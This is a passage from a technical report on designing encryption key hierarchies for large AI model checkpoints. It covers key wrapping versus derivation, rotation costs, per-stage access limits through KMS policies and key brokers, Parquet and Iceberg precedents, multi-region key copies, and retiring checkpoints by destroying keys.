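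Replacing a parent key takes much more work than replacing a wrapping key, because it changes every key derived from it. The developer would have to re-encrypt all 2 TB of the checkpoint. If a checkpoint key wraps random data keys, the developer can replace it by re-wrapping 50,000 short keys, without re-encrypting the weights. A leaked parent key is also worse than a leaked wrapping key, because the developer can't make it useless by deleting wrapped data keys. An attacker can recompute the data keys from the parent key and the other derivation inputs, which usually aren't secret.

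A developer can combine the two methods by generating a random parent key for each checkpoint, wrapping it with the root key, and deriving the data keys from the parent key. The developer could then change root keys by re-wrapping 1,000 parent keys, without re-encrypting any weights. Under Chen's rules, the developer can use the parent key only for derivation, not to wrap other keys.

AWS combines the two methods differently in its Hierarchical keyring, part of its encryption software. The software caches an intermediate key, called a branch key, locally. According to AWS, the software generates a random data key for each message, then derives a unique wrapping key for that data key from the branch key and a random 16-byte value. This still requires a record for each data key, but the developer can replace any data key without affecting the others. Google also uses both methods. For most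 of its backup files, it derives the data key from a key in Keystore and a random value for each file.

For checkpoints, random data keys are probably the safer default. Their records take up little space, and the developer can replace a key without keeping a list of exceptions. Deriving keys makes more sense when the pieces are so small and numerous that records become a burden, as with 25 million slices per checkpoint.

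### How much work does routine rotation take?

Many organisations replace their root keys on a schedule, often because a regulation or contract requires it. If the developer wants to stop using the old root key altogether, it has to re-wrap every key that the old one wraps directly. For the example's 1,000 checkpoints, assuming each re-wrap takes one operation to unwrap the key and another to wrap it again, the work is:

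| Keys directly under the root key | Re-wraps | Shortest time at 10,000 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| A data key for each tensor | 50 million | 2 h 47 min |
| A data key for each file | 2 million | 6 min 40 s |
| A data key for each shard, or a wrapping key for each process and save | 500,000 | 1 min 40 s |
| A wrapping key for each checkpoint | 1,000 | 0.2 s |

Even the requests in the first row would cost only about $300 at AWS's listed price. Updating the key records is harder. If they are stored in the same files as the weights, the developer will usually have to rewrite each file in cloud storage, which means rewriting 2,000 TB in every region. The same applies if the developer leaves encryption to S3, because changing an object's key means reading and rewriting the object, according to AWS.

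Parquet's tools can keep key records in a small separate file next to each data file, so that rotating keys doesn't change the data files. This isn't the default, and the Java code can't rotate keys stored inside the data files. In the example, the program would have to replace 2 million of these small files in each region. For each file, it saves the new records under a temporary name, deletes the old file and then renames the new one, so a loader that looks for the records between the last two steps won't find them.

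Parquet's method also loses some of the advantage of an intermediate level. To replace a root key, a program could re-wrap each intermediate key and leave the wrapped data keys unchanged. The Java tools instead generate new intermediate keys and re-wrap all the data keys locally. The rotation program also caches each new intermediate key and uses it for many files. If it processed 10,000 of the example's files in 10 minutes, one new key could protect 10 TB across five checkpoints, although each old key protected only 4 GB. A checkpoint developer should instead re-wrap the existing intermediate keys and store each wrapped checkpoint key in one place, so that replacing the root key changes only 1,000 records.

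### Why do old key versions postpone this work?

Most routine rotations involve no re-wrapping, because the key service keeps the old versions of the root key. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* explains that KMS wraps keys with the newest version and automatically selects the right older version to unwrap existing keys. Google's Keystore works similarly. After a rotation, the example's next checkpoint would use the new version, and the previous 1,000 would stay as they were.

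Before destroying an old version of the root key or moving to a different root key or provider, the developer has to re-wrap everything that still depends on the old version. An intermediate level saves the most work then. If the developer has deleted all the checkpoints that used the old version, it has nothing to re-wrap.

Keeping old versions also limits the security benefit of rotation. AWS recommends against rotating KMS keys unless a rule requires it, and says that rotation adds no security because the old versions can still decrypt the data. A thief who gains permission to use a root key can have the service unwrap keys that were wrapped under any version of it.

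Two other common reasons for rotation, possible leaks and overuse, are weak here. AWS says KMS root keys never exist in readable form outside its security hardware. Too many uses can make a key less secure, but KMS derives a fresh key for each request, and AWS estimates that one root key can safely handle 2<sup>50</sup> encryption requests, more than a quadrillion. Wrapping all 50 million of the example's tensor keys would use a tiny fraction of that.

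This reasoning doesn't apply to checkpoint keys, which every replica holds in ordinary memory. But a developer that creates a new key for each checkpoint already limits how much data each key protects, so it doesn't need a separate rotation schedule for new data.

Some root keys don't support automatic rotation. On AWS, these include RSA keys and keys in custom key stores. To rotate one, the developer has to create a new root key, configure the training software to use it and keep the old one as long as any checkpoint depends on it. Loaders then use the root key identifier in each key record to request the right root key.

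## Can separate keys limit a reader to part of the weights?

A developer needs group keys, the optional level above the data keys, only if some readers should get less than the whole model. Separate keys can limit such a reader to part of the weights if each data key the reader receives covers only weights they may see, and they have no way to obtain the other keys. CryptoTensors doesn't limit a reader to part of a file, because its single master key unwraps every tensor's data key.

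### Which readers need only part of a model?

Most readers that need only part of the weights are machines that run a model together. In a pipeline, each machine runs one stage, made up of consecutive layers, and passes its results to the next machine. If the example model runs in four stages, each stage needs 16 layers, or about 12,500 tensors and 500 GB. An expert worker in a mixture-of-experts model holds some of the experts from each layer, usually along with the tensors that all workers share. A tensor-parallel worker holds a slice of nearly every matrix, and the workers compute each layer together.

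People may also need to read only part of the weights. A customer may own an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a base model for a particular task. A researcher may want to study a few layers.

| Reader | Weights it needs | Fewest data keys that work | Data keys that allow later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline stage | All tensors in some layers | One per stage | One per layer |
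| Expert worker | Some experts in each layer, plus shared tensors | One per worker, plus one for shared tensors | One per tensor |
| Tensor-parallel worker | A slice of nearly every matrix | One per worker, plus one for shared tensors | One for each of many narrow slices |
| Adapter user | The adapter | One per adapter | One per adapter |
| Researcher | A few layers | One per set of layers | One per layer or tensor |

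Giving every tensor its own key doesn't limit a tensor-parallel worker to its share of the weights. If eight workers each hold an eighth of every matrix, each one needs nearly every tensor's key and could decrypt almost the full 2 TB. To prevent this, the checkpoint writer has to slice the matrices before encryption and encrypt the slices under different keys.

Eight data keys would be enough to limit each worker to its own slices, about 250 GB. The first key could encrypt the first slice of every matrix, the second key the second slices, and so on, with a different nonce for each slice. A ninth key could cover the small tensors that every worker needs whole. The developer doesn't need a separate key for each of the 400,000 slices, because the keys only have to divide the weights the same way the readers do, and that often takes very few keys.

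Tensor keys can also give an expert worker access to more weights than it needs. In the converted copy of Kimi K3, one tensor holds the matrices of all 896 experts in a layer, so a worker that runs 56 of them would also get the key to the other 840. If each expert has its own tensors, tensor keys can limit a worker to the experts it runs, and the developer can move a busy expert to another machine without encrypting it again.

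An adapter normally has its own file, so one data key per adapter is enough to stop customers from reading one another's adapters. These keys protect the base model only if the developer runs it, since a customer who runs the adapter on its own machines needs the base weights too. If the developer merges the adapter into the base model, the result is a full checkpoint, and separate keys can no longer limit a reader to the adapter.

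A researcher who only inspects the weights of layers 20 to 22 needs three layer keys. To see how those layers respond to text, the researcher must also run every earlier layer or start from saved intermediate results.

### Can each group have its own root key?

The simplest way to enforce the limit is to give each group its own root key, with a policy that lists the roles that may use it. The machines in stage 2 share a role that appears only in the policy for stage 2's root key, so the key service unwraps stage 2's group key for them and rejects their requests to unwrap the others. An administrator can check one short policy to see who may read a group.

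AWS's *Resource quotas* gives a default limit of 100,000 customer-managed root keys per account in each region, which AWS will raise on request. Another cloud provider has the same default for symmetric keys, according to Nebius' *Quotas and constraints in Key Management Service*, and counts a deleted key towards the quota for 30 days. At AWS's price of $1 a month for each root key, the example would need the following in each region:

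| One root key for each | Root keys if all checkpoints share them | Monthly cost | Root keys if each checkpoint has its own | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | 4 | $4 | 4,000 | $4,000 |
| Layer | 64 | $64 | 64,000 | $64,000 |
| Tensor | 50,000 | $50,000 | 50 million | $50 million |

With shared root keys, a role that can read stage 2 of one checkpoint can read stage 2 of all 1,000. That suits serving machines, which move from one checkpoint to the next, but a researcher may need access to only one. Separate root keys for each checkpoint make that restriction possible, at a cost that is reasonable for stages but hard to justify for layers.

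### How does a policy test the encryption context?

A developer can instead wrap all the group keys under one root key and record each group in the encryption context. This statement in the root key's policy, modelled on one in AWS's *Encryption context*, limits the machines in stage 2 to their part of checkpoint 41,000:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/Stage2"},
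  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "kms:EncryptionContext:checkpoint": "41000",
      "kms:EncryptionContext:stage": "2"
    }
  }
}
```

The statement allows the role `Stage2` to unwrap a key only if the request contains both values. A machine with this role can't get around the restriction by sending a false context. Suppose it obtains the wrapped group key for stage 3. If it sends the true context, the policy doesn't allow the request. If it sends the context for stage 2, the policy allows the request, but decryption fails because the writer bound the key to stage 3 when wrapping it.

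AWS uses the same mechanism for its own services. AWS's *Creating grants* shows a permission that lets DynamoDB, an AWS database service, use a customer's key only when the context contains the customer's account number and the name of a particular table. A developer that leaves encryption to S3 can set a similar condition on object names, unless it turns on bucket keys, which put only the bucket's name in the context.

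Policies of this kind are easy to get wrong. AWS warns against using the `ForAllValues` operator to test a single context value, because the condition then also accepts requests that omit the value. Earlier versions of AWS's documentation contained this mistake, and KMS now rejects new policies that repeat it. If the developer in the example also keeps a checkpoint key for full loads, that key has no stage in its context, so the mistake could let a machine in stage 2 unwrap it and read all 2 TB.

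Another statement that lets the role unwrap keys without conditions would also remove the limit. The developer can prevent this by adding a statement that denies the role any request in which the stage isn't 2, because a denial in a key policy overrides every permission, whatever its source.

RSA root keys don't accept an encryption context, so a developer whose training processes wrap data keys locally with a public key can't use this method for those keys. KMS writes the context to its logs in readable form, so group names shouldn't reveal anything about an unreleased model. The same logs let the developer see which stage's key each caller unwrapped.

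### How many readers fit in a policy?

AWS limits each key policy to 32,768 bytes, according to *Creating a key policy*. Without spaces, the statement above takes up about 225 bytes, so a policy has room for about 145 like it. Four stages need four statements if the policy doesn't distinguish between checkpoints. With a separate statement for each stage of each of 1,000 checkpoints, the policy would need 4,000 statements, or about 900 KB.

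Listing individual tensors would fill a policy even faster. At 50 characters each, about 650 names would use up the 32 KB, and a single stage has 12,500 tensors. Wildcards save space but can match unintended layers. For example, `layers.1*` matches layers 10 to 19 as well as layer 1, while `layers.1.*` matches only layer 1.

A policy can also take the required value from the caller's identity. In one AWS example, a single statement lets all members of a team share a root key but lets each member decrypt only data with their own user name in its context. A developer could similarly label each role with its stage number and have the policy compare that label with the context. One statement would then cover any number of stages, but anyone who could change the labels could change which stages each role can read.

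Grants are permissions that a program can attach to a root key, and later remove, without editing the policy, which makes them useful for temporary access. AWS allows 50,000 grants on each root key by default. Each grant can require up to eight name-value pairs, with a limit of 384 characters. All the pairs must match, so a grant can't allow "layer 20 or layer 21", and a researcher who needs three layers needs three grants. If each of the 100 replicas ran on four machines and each machine had its own grants for 16 layers, the developer would need 6,400 grants, well within the quota. Separate grants for every checkpoint would raise that to 6.4 million, far over the quota.

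Changes to grants usually take effect within five minutes, so a developer that wants to cut off a reader immediately would do better to also remove that reader's access to the encrypted files.

### What does a key broker add?

A key broker makes its decision depend on the machine that asks, as well as on the caller's credentials. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee, an open-source broker for programs that run in protected environments, where the hardware isolates a program from the machine that hosts it. A developer could use it for a pipeline like this:

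1. The developer stores each group key in Trustee under a three-part path, such as `checkpoint-41000/group-key/stage-2`.
2. A machine in stage 2 starts in a protected environment and requests that path. It sends evidence from its hardware about the state of the processor, the GPU and the software.
3. Trustee compares the evidence with known good values.
4. Trustee applies a policy that determines which keys a machine in that state may have. By default, it refuses any machine without valid evidence.
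5. The machine receives the group key and unwraps its data keys.

The evidence proves what software the machine runs, but all four stages probably run the same software, so a policy that checked only the software would give every machine every group key. Trustee's policies can also check the requested path and the configuration that the machine received at startup, which could include its stage number.

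AWS offers something similar in its key service, KMS. A program in one of AWS's protected environments sends a signed description of that environment with its request. According to AWS, KMS compares the description with the key policy, then encrypts its reply so that only the program in that environment can read it. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* lists five operations, including Decrypt, for which a policy can require a particular software image. The list doesn't include ReEncrypt, which moves a wrapped key from one root key to another. A reader that has to prove its state therefore shouldn't have permission to use ReEncrypt, or it might be able to move the key to a root key with a looser policy. AWS's sample policy gives ordinary users permission to use both Decrypt and ReEncrypt.

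A developer could also build a broker that releases selected data keys instead of group keys. The broker would unwrap the checkpoint key once, look up the data keys for the 12,500 tensors in stage 2, and send them to the machine, a total of 400 KB. The developer could change which tensors a reader gets by editing the broker's policy, without re-wrapping any keys. But the broker would hold the key to the whole checkpoint, so an attacker who broke into it could decrypt all 2 TB.

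Some data storage systems also use brokers. *File encryption for the lakehouse* (amdatalakehouse, 2026) reports that version 1.11 of Apache Iceberg, a system for managing large tables, added table encryption in May. It has three levels of keys and uses the catalogue, the service that keeps track of the tables, as the broker.

A broker that a developer runs itself has no fixed quota, because its capacity depends on the developer's servers. NVIDIA's guide covers only a test installation and gives no request rates. If the broker needs KMS to unwrap its keys, those requests count towards the ordinary KMS quotas.

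### How do companies limit access to columns of a table?

Parquet's column keys are the closest precedent in everyday use, applying the first method above to columns instead of layers. A guide to Apache Parquet encryption on IBM's cloud gives the setting `k2:SSN,Address;k3:CreditCard`. Each of the three columns gets its own random data key. Master key k2 protects the data keys for the first two columns, and k3 protects the data key for the third. Someone who may use only k2 can read the first two columns but not the third.

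Uber adopted column keys for a data store of hundreds of petabytes. *One Stone, Three Birds* (2022) explains that staff label each column by the kind of data it contains. The label determines which key encrypts the column, and the key's policy determines which groups of people can read it. Uber copies the labels into the table descriptions that programs already read, because a single query might otherwise send millions of requests to the system that stores the labels. A checkpoint's index could record each tensor's group for the same reason.

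Uber measured how much encryption slowed test jobs, including the time to obtain keys. With 60% of the columns encrypted, writing took 5.7% longer and reading 3.7% longer. The Presto project, which develops a program for querying large tables, repeats these figures and reports that the program's users saw no visible difference in interactive queries after deployment.

The percentages from Uber's test don't apply to checkpoints. The test used AES-CTR, a cipher mode that is faster than AES-GCM but can't detect tampering. Its figures also combine encryption time with the time spent obtaining keys, so they don't show how much of the slowdown came from having many keys. And loading a model involves little besides reading and decrypting, so encryption can slow it much more, as it did with CryptoTensors. Uber's system does show that a company can use key policies to control access to parts of its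 files on a very large scale.

A model loader should stop with an error if it can't get a key it needs. In Uber's system, when a user lacks the key to a column, a query can either fail or return empty values in place of the data. The equivalent of empty values for weights would be to fill the missing tensors with zeros. Because each layer adds its result to its input, a model with a zeroed layer might still run and produce plausible but worse answers.

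The groups also change less often in tables than in models. A column of credit card numbers stays sensitive whichever computers process it, but a developer may divide a model differently whenever it changes hardware. Even so, Uber lists label changes among its main difficulties, because it may have to rewrite petabytes of existing data to match the new labels.

### What happens when four pipeline stages become eight?

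Suppose the developer moves the example's model to smaller machines and replaces the four stages of 16 layers with eight stages of 8 layers. Each new stage needs about 6,250 tensors, or 250 GB. If every tensor has its own data key, and four group keys wrap those data keys, the developer can rearrange access without touching the weights:

1. A trusted program has the key service unwrap the four old group keys.
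2. It generates eight new group keys and has the service wrap them.
3. It unwraps the 50,000 data keys with the old group keys and wraps each one under the group key for its new stage.
4. It writes the new key records, checks that they work and deletes the old ones.

This takes 12 requests to the key service and rewrites about 12.5 MB of records. Doing it for all 1,000 checkpoints takes 12,000 requests and rewrites about 12.5 GB. As with routine rotation, the developer saves the most work by keeping the key records outside the weight files.

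Suppose instead that four processes had each written one stage as a 500 GB shard with a single data key. A machine that needed layers 0 to 7 would then also get the key to layers 8 to 15, so the developer would have to re-encrypt the weights:

| Arrangement before the change | Keys to re-wrap or policies to change | Weights to re-encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| One data key per tensor, wrapped by stage | 50,000 data keys | None |
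| One data key per layer, wrapped by stage | 64 data keys | None |
| One group key per layer, with the layer in the context | Policies for eight stages | None |
| One data key per stage-sized shard | Not enough on its own | 2 TB |

The step in the last row takes as much work as re-encrypting a checkpoint after its only data key leaks. The developer could halve that work by leaving the first half of each shard under its old key, but would still have to delete every old copy of each shard, because the old key decrypts both halves of those copies.

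The second row shows that this change doesn't require tensor keys. With 64 layer keys, the developer could end a stage after any layer. File keys would also work if the files held whole tensors in layer order, since the 2,000 files would divide evenly into eight groups of 250. The developer would need tensor keys only if the new groups cut across layers, as the groups for expert workers do.

The third row avoids re-wrapping because the context identifies a layer, which doesn't change. A policy can list several values for one name, so the developer replaces four lists of 16 layers with eight lists of 8. The drawback is that a machine running 8 layers has to make eight requests instead of one.

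Going back from eight stages to four is easy because the developer can give each machine two group keys. Similarly, if it cut the matrices for eight tensor-parallel workers and later uses four, it can give each worker two keys. Moving to 16 workers, however, would require re-encryption. A developer that expects such changes should encrypt the weights in the smallest pieces it is likely to need.

A reader that already has a data key can still use it after the key is re-wrapped or the policy changes. For example, a machine from the old first stage may have kept the data keys for layers 0 to 15. To remove its access to layers 8 to 15 of an existing checkpoint, the developer has to re-encrypt those layers with new data keys and delete the old copies, as after a leak. For later checkpoints, using new data keys is enough.

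### Is the separation real if one operator can request every key?

Separate group keys add little protection against someone who can obtain all of them, and default settings often give someone that access. The sample policy in AWS's documentation gives the account full access to the root key, so the account's administrators can grant themselves permission to unwrap with it. A second role, which manages the key, can't unwrap anything directly, but it can rewrite the policy or create a grant. AWS suggests allowing the account every operation except Decrypt. This prevents accidental access, but an administrator who can change the policy can remove the restriction.

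The developer can put the root keys for different groups in accounts with different administrators. A reader from another account then needs permission from both the key policy and its own account. This arrangement suits adapters that belong to different customers, or separate research teams. Setting up four accounts with four administrators for the stages of one pipeline would be a lot of trouble, particularly if the same team runs all four stages.

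One scheduler typically starts all the stages of a pipeline and assigns their roles, so an attacker who controls it can start a program in each role and collect every group key. Several stages may also share a host, which could then read the keys for all of them. Protected environments help because the host can't read the keys inside them, but the key policy must require proof that the program is running in one. Without this condition, a compromised host with permission to decrypt can use the key itself, according to *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, a check in the security-scanning tool Prowler.

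Even with that condition, the hardware does more to protect the keys than to separate the stages. In Trustee's design, the host supplies the startup configuration. A compromised host could therefore start four protected environments with four different stage numbers, and the broker might release a group key to each. The host still couldn't read the keys or the weights, but one key for the whole checkpoint would give the same protection. Someone who controls the broker's policy or its list of known good values could also approve software that leaks the keys.

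Separate keys do limit what weaker attackers can read. Someone who steals the memory or credentials of one pipeline machine gets 500 GB instead of 2 TB, and a quarter of the layers is far from a working model. A researcher who has only their own login can't read layers outside their group. Separate key requests for each group also make unusual access easier to notice. A stage 2 machine doesn't need stage 3's key, so the developer can set an alert for any such request, even one that the key service refuses.

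## How are millions of keys recorded, copied between regions and retired?

Limiting a reader to part of the weights works only if its loader can find the right key record for each piece. The example's 1,000 checkpoints, with 2,000 files each and copies in three regions, come to 6 million stored files. If every tensor has its own key, there are also 50 million key records, or 150 million with the copies. These records take up about 37.5 GB, compared with 6 PB of weights, so the hard part is keeping them correct. If one bit of a wrapped data key changes, nobody can decrypt the tensor.

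Suppose a bug corrupts one record in a million. That ruins about 50 tensors with tensor keys or about two files with file keys, and either way 2 GB of weights is lost. But the 50 tensors are probably spread across about 49 checkpoints, and a loader should reject a checkpoint with a missing tensor. Tensor keys would therefore damage about 5% of the checkpoints, and file keys about 0.2%.

If a record is corrupted while the developer copies it to another region, a good copy still exists elsewhere, but a record that was wrong from the start is useless in all three regions. The writer can catch an initial error by using the stored record to read each piece back before erasing the readable data key.

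### Where should the key records go?

The developer can put key records in the header of each weight file, in one index for each checkpoint, or in a database that covers all the checkpoints:

| Place | Weights lost if the records are damaged and no copy exists | Copying a checkpoint | Renaming a file | Replacing the wrapping key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File header | 1 GB | The records go with the files | No effect | Rewrite 2,000 files |
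| Checkpoint index | 2 TB | Copy the index too | Update the index | Rewrite one index |
| Database | Up to 2,000 TB | Copy the database separately | Update the database if it uses file names | Update the records |

Apache Parquet's specification describes one way to store key records outside the data files. The reader finds the wrapped key using a short number in the file and the file's path. If a program moves the file without updating its record, the reader can't find the key. A developer can avoid this by giving each file a random identifier and using that instead of the path to look up the record.

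A database makes it easy to find every record that depends on an old root key, but its records can stop matching the files. If the developer restores the database from yesterday's backup, the checkpoints saved since that backup have files but no keys. Checkpoints also can't be loaded while the database is unavailable.

An index is easier to keep consistent because the coordinating process can save it last, as PyTorch does with its metadata file. If the job crashes before that, it leaves files that nobody can read, but no loader will treat them as a finished checkpoint. Copies to other regions should also save the index last.

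The developer could also keep the tensor records in the index or the file headers and store the 1,000 wrapped checkpoint keys, which are easy to back up, in a small database.

### How does a loader detect a swapped file?

Giving every tensor its own data key doesn't stop an attacker with write access to storage from swapping in an old tensor. Replacing only the encrypted weights fails because the current key record contains a different key. But the attacker can restore the old weights and their old key record together. Both are genuine, so the loader unwraps the old key, checks the old tag and accepts the old tensor.

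To prevent this, the writer binds each key record to the piece it belongs to. If the key service wraps the key, the writer can put the piece's identity in the encryption context. If a program wraps the key itself or encrypts the weights, it can pass the identity to AES-GCM as additional authenticated data, or AAD. This is text that the cipher includes in the tag calculation but doesn't encrypt. For one block of a tensor, the text might be:

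`run=7; save=c41f; step=41000; tensor=layers.12.down_proj; block=3`

The loader builds this text from what it is supposed to load and supplies it when decrypting, so a record from step 40,000 fails the check. The loader must not copy the text from the file, because an old file would then supply its own step number and pass.

In an example from Apache Parquet's specification, a table's files have identities such as `employees_23May2018.part0`. A reader opening this version of the table should reject a file labelled 2016 or `contractors`. It should also be given the number of parts and check that all of them are present, since no tag can reveal that a whole file is missing. Parquet adds a random file identifier and each piece's position automatically, but the writer has to supply the table name and date, so protection against swapping whole files is off by default.

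The identity should contain only names that never change. If it included the storage path, the developer would have to re-encrypt the weights whenever a file moved. The run, step and tensor name are safe choices, but they don't distinguish between two attempts to save the same step after a crash, so the example also includes a random value, `save=c41f`, to tell the attempts apart.

An attacker could also cut the end off a file. Apache Iceberg's *AES GCM Stream file format extension*, which specifies how Iceberg encrypts files in blocks, includes each block's number in that block's additional authenticated data (AAD). This lets readers detect reordered blocks, but the remaining blocks still pass authentication if the last few are removed. The specification therefore requires readers to get the file's length from a trusted source, not from the storage system.

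None of these checks helps if the loader requests the latest checkpoint and the attacker restores an entire older one, including its index. The loader needs to get the expected step number, or a hash of the index, from somewhere the attacker can't write.

### How does Iceberg store keys inside other files?

Apache Iceberg, the table system that added encryption in version 1.11, has a similar problem because one table can have a huge number of files.

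Iceberg organises a table as a tree. The table metadata lists snapshots, each of which is the state of the table at one moment. Each snapshot has a manifest list, which lists all its manifests. Each manifest lists a set of data files, and the data files contain the rows. A snapshot is the closest equivalent of a checkpoint, and its manifest list and manifests serve the same purpose as a checkpoint's index.

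Apache Iceberg's *Encryption* explains where each key goes:

| Key | What it encrypts | Where Iceberg stores it |
|---|---|---|
| Data file key | One data file | In the manifest that lists the file |
| Manifest key | One manifest | In the manifest list |
| Manifest list key | One manifest list | In the table metadata, encrypted with the wrapping key |
| Wrapping key | Manifest list keys | In the table metadata, wrapped by the root key |
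| Root key | Wrapping keys | In the key service |

A design note for the Rust version of Iceberg, which the developer xanderbailey discussed in March 2026, sets out how a program reads the table:

1. It finds the snapshot's encrypted manifest list key in the table metadata.
2. It asks the key service to unwrap the wrapping key, unless it already has that key in its cache.
3. It uses the wrapping key to decrypt the manifest list key, then opens the manifest list.
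4. It takes the manifest keys from the list and opens the manifests it needs.
5. It takes the data file keys from the manifests and reads the data files.

The program makes at most one request to the key service, however many data files the snapshot contains.

The table metadata file isn't encrypted, because it contains neither rows nor statistics about them, but an attacker who could change it might still point readers to an old snapshot. Under Apache Iceberg's rules, the catalogue therefore must not rely on a metadata file in storage that an attacker could alter. The catalogue can keep the metadata in trusted storage or check it against a checksum kept elsewhere.

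### Does Iceberg wrap each file's key separately?

According to Apache Iceberg's documentation, the wrapping key encrypts only the keys for manifest lists. The keys for manifests and data files are not wrapped individually, and only the encryption of the parent file protects them. For most files, this contradicts Google's *Announcing Apache Iceberg 1.11.0* (2026), which describes a three-level scheme where the root key wraps the wrapping keys and each wrapping key wraps "a unique, per-file data-encryption key".

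The developers' notes agree with the documentation, and the note that xanderbailey discussed explicitly rules out wrapping these keys individually. In May 2026, Xander, a developer working on the Rust version, wrote to the project's mailing list that each file's record contains its data key in readable form. The developers had worked out this format from the Java code to match it byte for byte. Google's description is probably a simplification that is correct only for manifest lists.

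In Iceberg's design, a decrypted manifest contains usable keys for all the data files it lists. If a crash report or debugging tool saved the manifest's contents, anyone who obtained them and could also copy the data files could read the data. If a wrapping key protected each file's key separately, they would still need the wrapping key.

Xander's message also describes a risk for long-lived archives. Iceberg's specification let each implementation choose the format of these key records, so a program could follow the specification and still be unable to read tables that another program had encrypted. Xander proposed documenting the existing format.

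Small ambiguities in such a document can cause failures. A draft that the developer szlta reviewed in May 2026 defined a record's file length as the length before encryption, but a later draft defines it as the length after encryption. For a 1 GB file in blocks of 1 MiB, Iceberg's default, the two lengths differ by about 27 KB. A loader that used the wrong definition would reject every intact file. A developer that expects to keep checkpoints for years should write down the exact format of its key records and test it with a second, independent loader.

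### How does Iceberg replace its wrapping keys?

Iceberg reuses a wrapping key for a fixed period, then generates a new one for later snapshots. The design note that xanderbailey discussed gives a default period of 730 days, based on NIST guidance. Iceberg keeps the old wrapping keys so that readers can still open older snapshots, and it doesn't rewrite any data.

Iceberg stores a creation time with each wrapping key to track when the key is due for replacement. It also uses that time as AAD when encrypting manifest list keys, so an attacker who changed the time to keep an old key in use would make those manifest list keys impossible to decrypt.

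This schedule would do little to limit exposure for checkpoints. If the example's developer saved all 1,000 checkpoints within two years as snapshots of one table, a single wrapping key could protect all 2,000 TB. Iceberg also requires the catalogue to keep a table's root key identifier unchanged for the table's life. The key service can create new versions of that root key, but the developer can't move the table to a different root key. A checkpoint archive may outlive the developer's contract with one cloud provider, so its format should let the developer replace the root key.

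### What would a checkpoint index like Iceberg's expose?

A developer could put all 50,000 tensor keys in an encrypted index and have the key service wrap only the key to the index. The 100 replicas would then make 100 requests in total, as they would with one wrapping key per checkpoint. Anyone who could open the index could read the entire 2 TB.

Saving could work as it does in Iceberg, where worker machines generate the keys for data files and the driver that coordinates them generates the keys for the metadata files above. Each of the 500 training processes would generate keys for its own tensors, encrypt the tensors and send the keys to the coordinator. The coordinator would write the index and make one request to have the index's key wrapped, whereas Parquet's double wrapping takes 500 requests per save. An attacker who broke into an ordinary training process would get the keys to 4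 GB, but one who broke into the coordinator would get the keys to 2 TB. The developer would also need to encrypt the connections between the processes and the coordinator, because the keys would be sent over them in readable form.

Storing the data keys in the index would expose them to programs that don't need them. A tool that only displays tensor names and shapes would have to decrypt the index, which would load every data key into memory. The developer can avoid this by keeping names, shapes and file positions in one index and the keys in another.

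To limit readers to part of the weights, the developer would have to split the key index, for example into four indexes of about 3 MB each, one per pipeline stage. The keys to these indexes would then work like group keys. A top index containing all four would reduce a full load from four requests to one, but anyone who opened it could read the whole model.

Iceberg's arrangement doesn't reduce requests or exposure compared with using one wrapping key per checkpoint. It avoids 50,000 local wrapping operations, but those take very little time. Its single encrypted index also lets the loader check that the list of pieces is complete, but a developer can get the same check by signing an index of individually wrapped keys. The signed index is safer because a leaked copy would be useless to anyone without the wrapping key.

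### How can three regions read the same checkpoint?

If only one region could unwrap the keys, an outage there would stop every region from loading the checkpoint. The developer has three ways to let each region unwrap keys locally.

**A developer can replicate the root key across regions.** AWS offers multi-Region keys, which are related root keys with the same key material and key ID. According to AWS, a key in Oregon can decrypt what its counterpart in Sydney encrypted, so the developer can copy the weights and key records without changing them. This suits developers that encrypt their own files, and AWS says its client-side encryption libraries can use these keys.

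The developer manages each related key separately, so a reader who loses access in one region may still have it in another. AWS's *Security considerations for multi-Region keys* advises customers to use such keys only when they need them, because the key material crosses regional boundaries and several related keys can decrypt the same data. Permission to replicate a key also authorises that transfer, as AWS's *Control access to multi-Region keys* points out, so few people should have it. Customers can also write a policy that forbids creating multi-Region keys. AWS doesn't offer multi-Region keys in custom key stores, so a developer that keeps its root keys in one needs another method.

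**Re-wrapping the keys for each region** keeps the root keys separate. After copying a checkpoint, a program calls the key service in the first region to unwrap the checkpoint key, then calls the services in the other two regions to wrap it under their own root keys. However, the program handles readable keys and needs permissions in all three regions, so an attacker who controlled it could unwrap the key to any checkpoint. The key records also differ between regions, so if these were stored in the file headers, the program would have to change every header it copied.

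**The key record should hold one wrapped copy of the checkpoint key for each region.** When saving, the writer has each region's service wrap the same key and puts all three wrapped copies in the record, so the files and records can be identical everywhere. *SAFE* (Sullivan, 2026) proposes a similar file format, which encrypts the contents once and includes a separately wrapped copy of the content key for each recipient. The proposal was a draft that expired in September 2026, so developers should treat it as a design to learn from, not a standard. A SAFE reader tries the wrapped copies until one works, but a checkpoint loader should choose the copy labelled with its own region to avoid failed requests.

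The table shows how many requests each method adds for 1,000 checkpoints, beyond wrapping the keys once in the first region. It assumes that all the checkpoints share one root key, or one in each region:

| Method | With a wrapping key for each checkpoint | With tensor keys directly under the root key | Key records in each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate the root key | 2 | 2 | Identical |
| Re-wrap for each region | 3,000 | 150 million | Different |
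| Store one wrapped copy for each region | 2,000 | 100 million | Identical |

At AWS's listed price, 150 million requests cost about $450, so the requests themselves are affordable. With a wrapping key for each checkpoint, any of the three methods takes very little work.

If every region stores every checkpoint, all three methods also expose the same weights. An attacker who can use the root key in any region can unwrap every checkpoint's key and decrypt the copies in all three regions. Separate root keys reduce exposure only if some region doesn't need every checkpoint. Suppose the third region serves 100 of the 1,000 checkpoints. With a replicated root key, an attacker who can use that region's key can unwrap the keys to all 1,000, provided they also get the records and files from the other regions. With separate root keys, the developer can wrap only those 100 checkpoints' keys for that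 region, so the attacker can read at most 200 TB.

Storing one wrapped copy for each region makes this restriction easy to apply, because the writer can leave out a copy. The writer has to reach every region's key service while saving, but if one is unavailable, it can finish the save and add the missing copy later. Adding a fourth region would take 2,000 requests, 1,000 to unwrap the existing checkpoint keys and 1,000 to wrap them for the new region.

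### How does destroying a key retire a checkpoint?

Destroying the only key that can unwrap a checkpoint's data keys makes every copy of the checkpoint unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. To retire one of the example's checkpoints by deleting its files, the developer has to find 6,000 stored files and any backups or earlier versions of them. If the checkpoint has its own root key, the developer only has to delete that key in each region.

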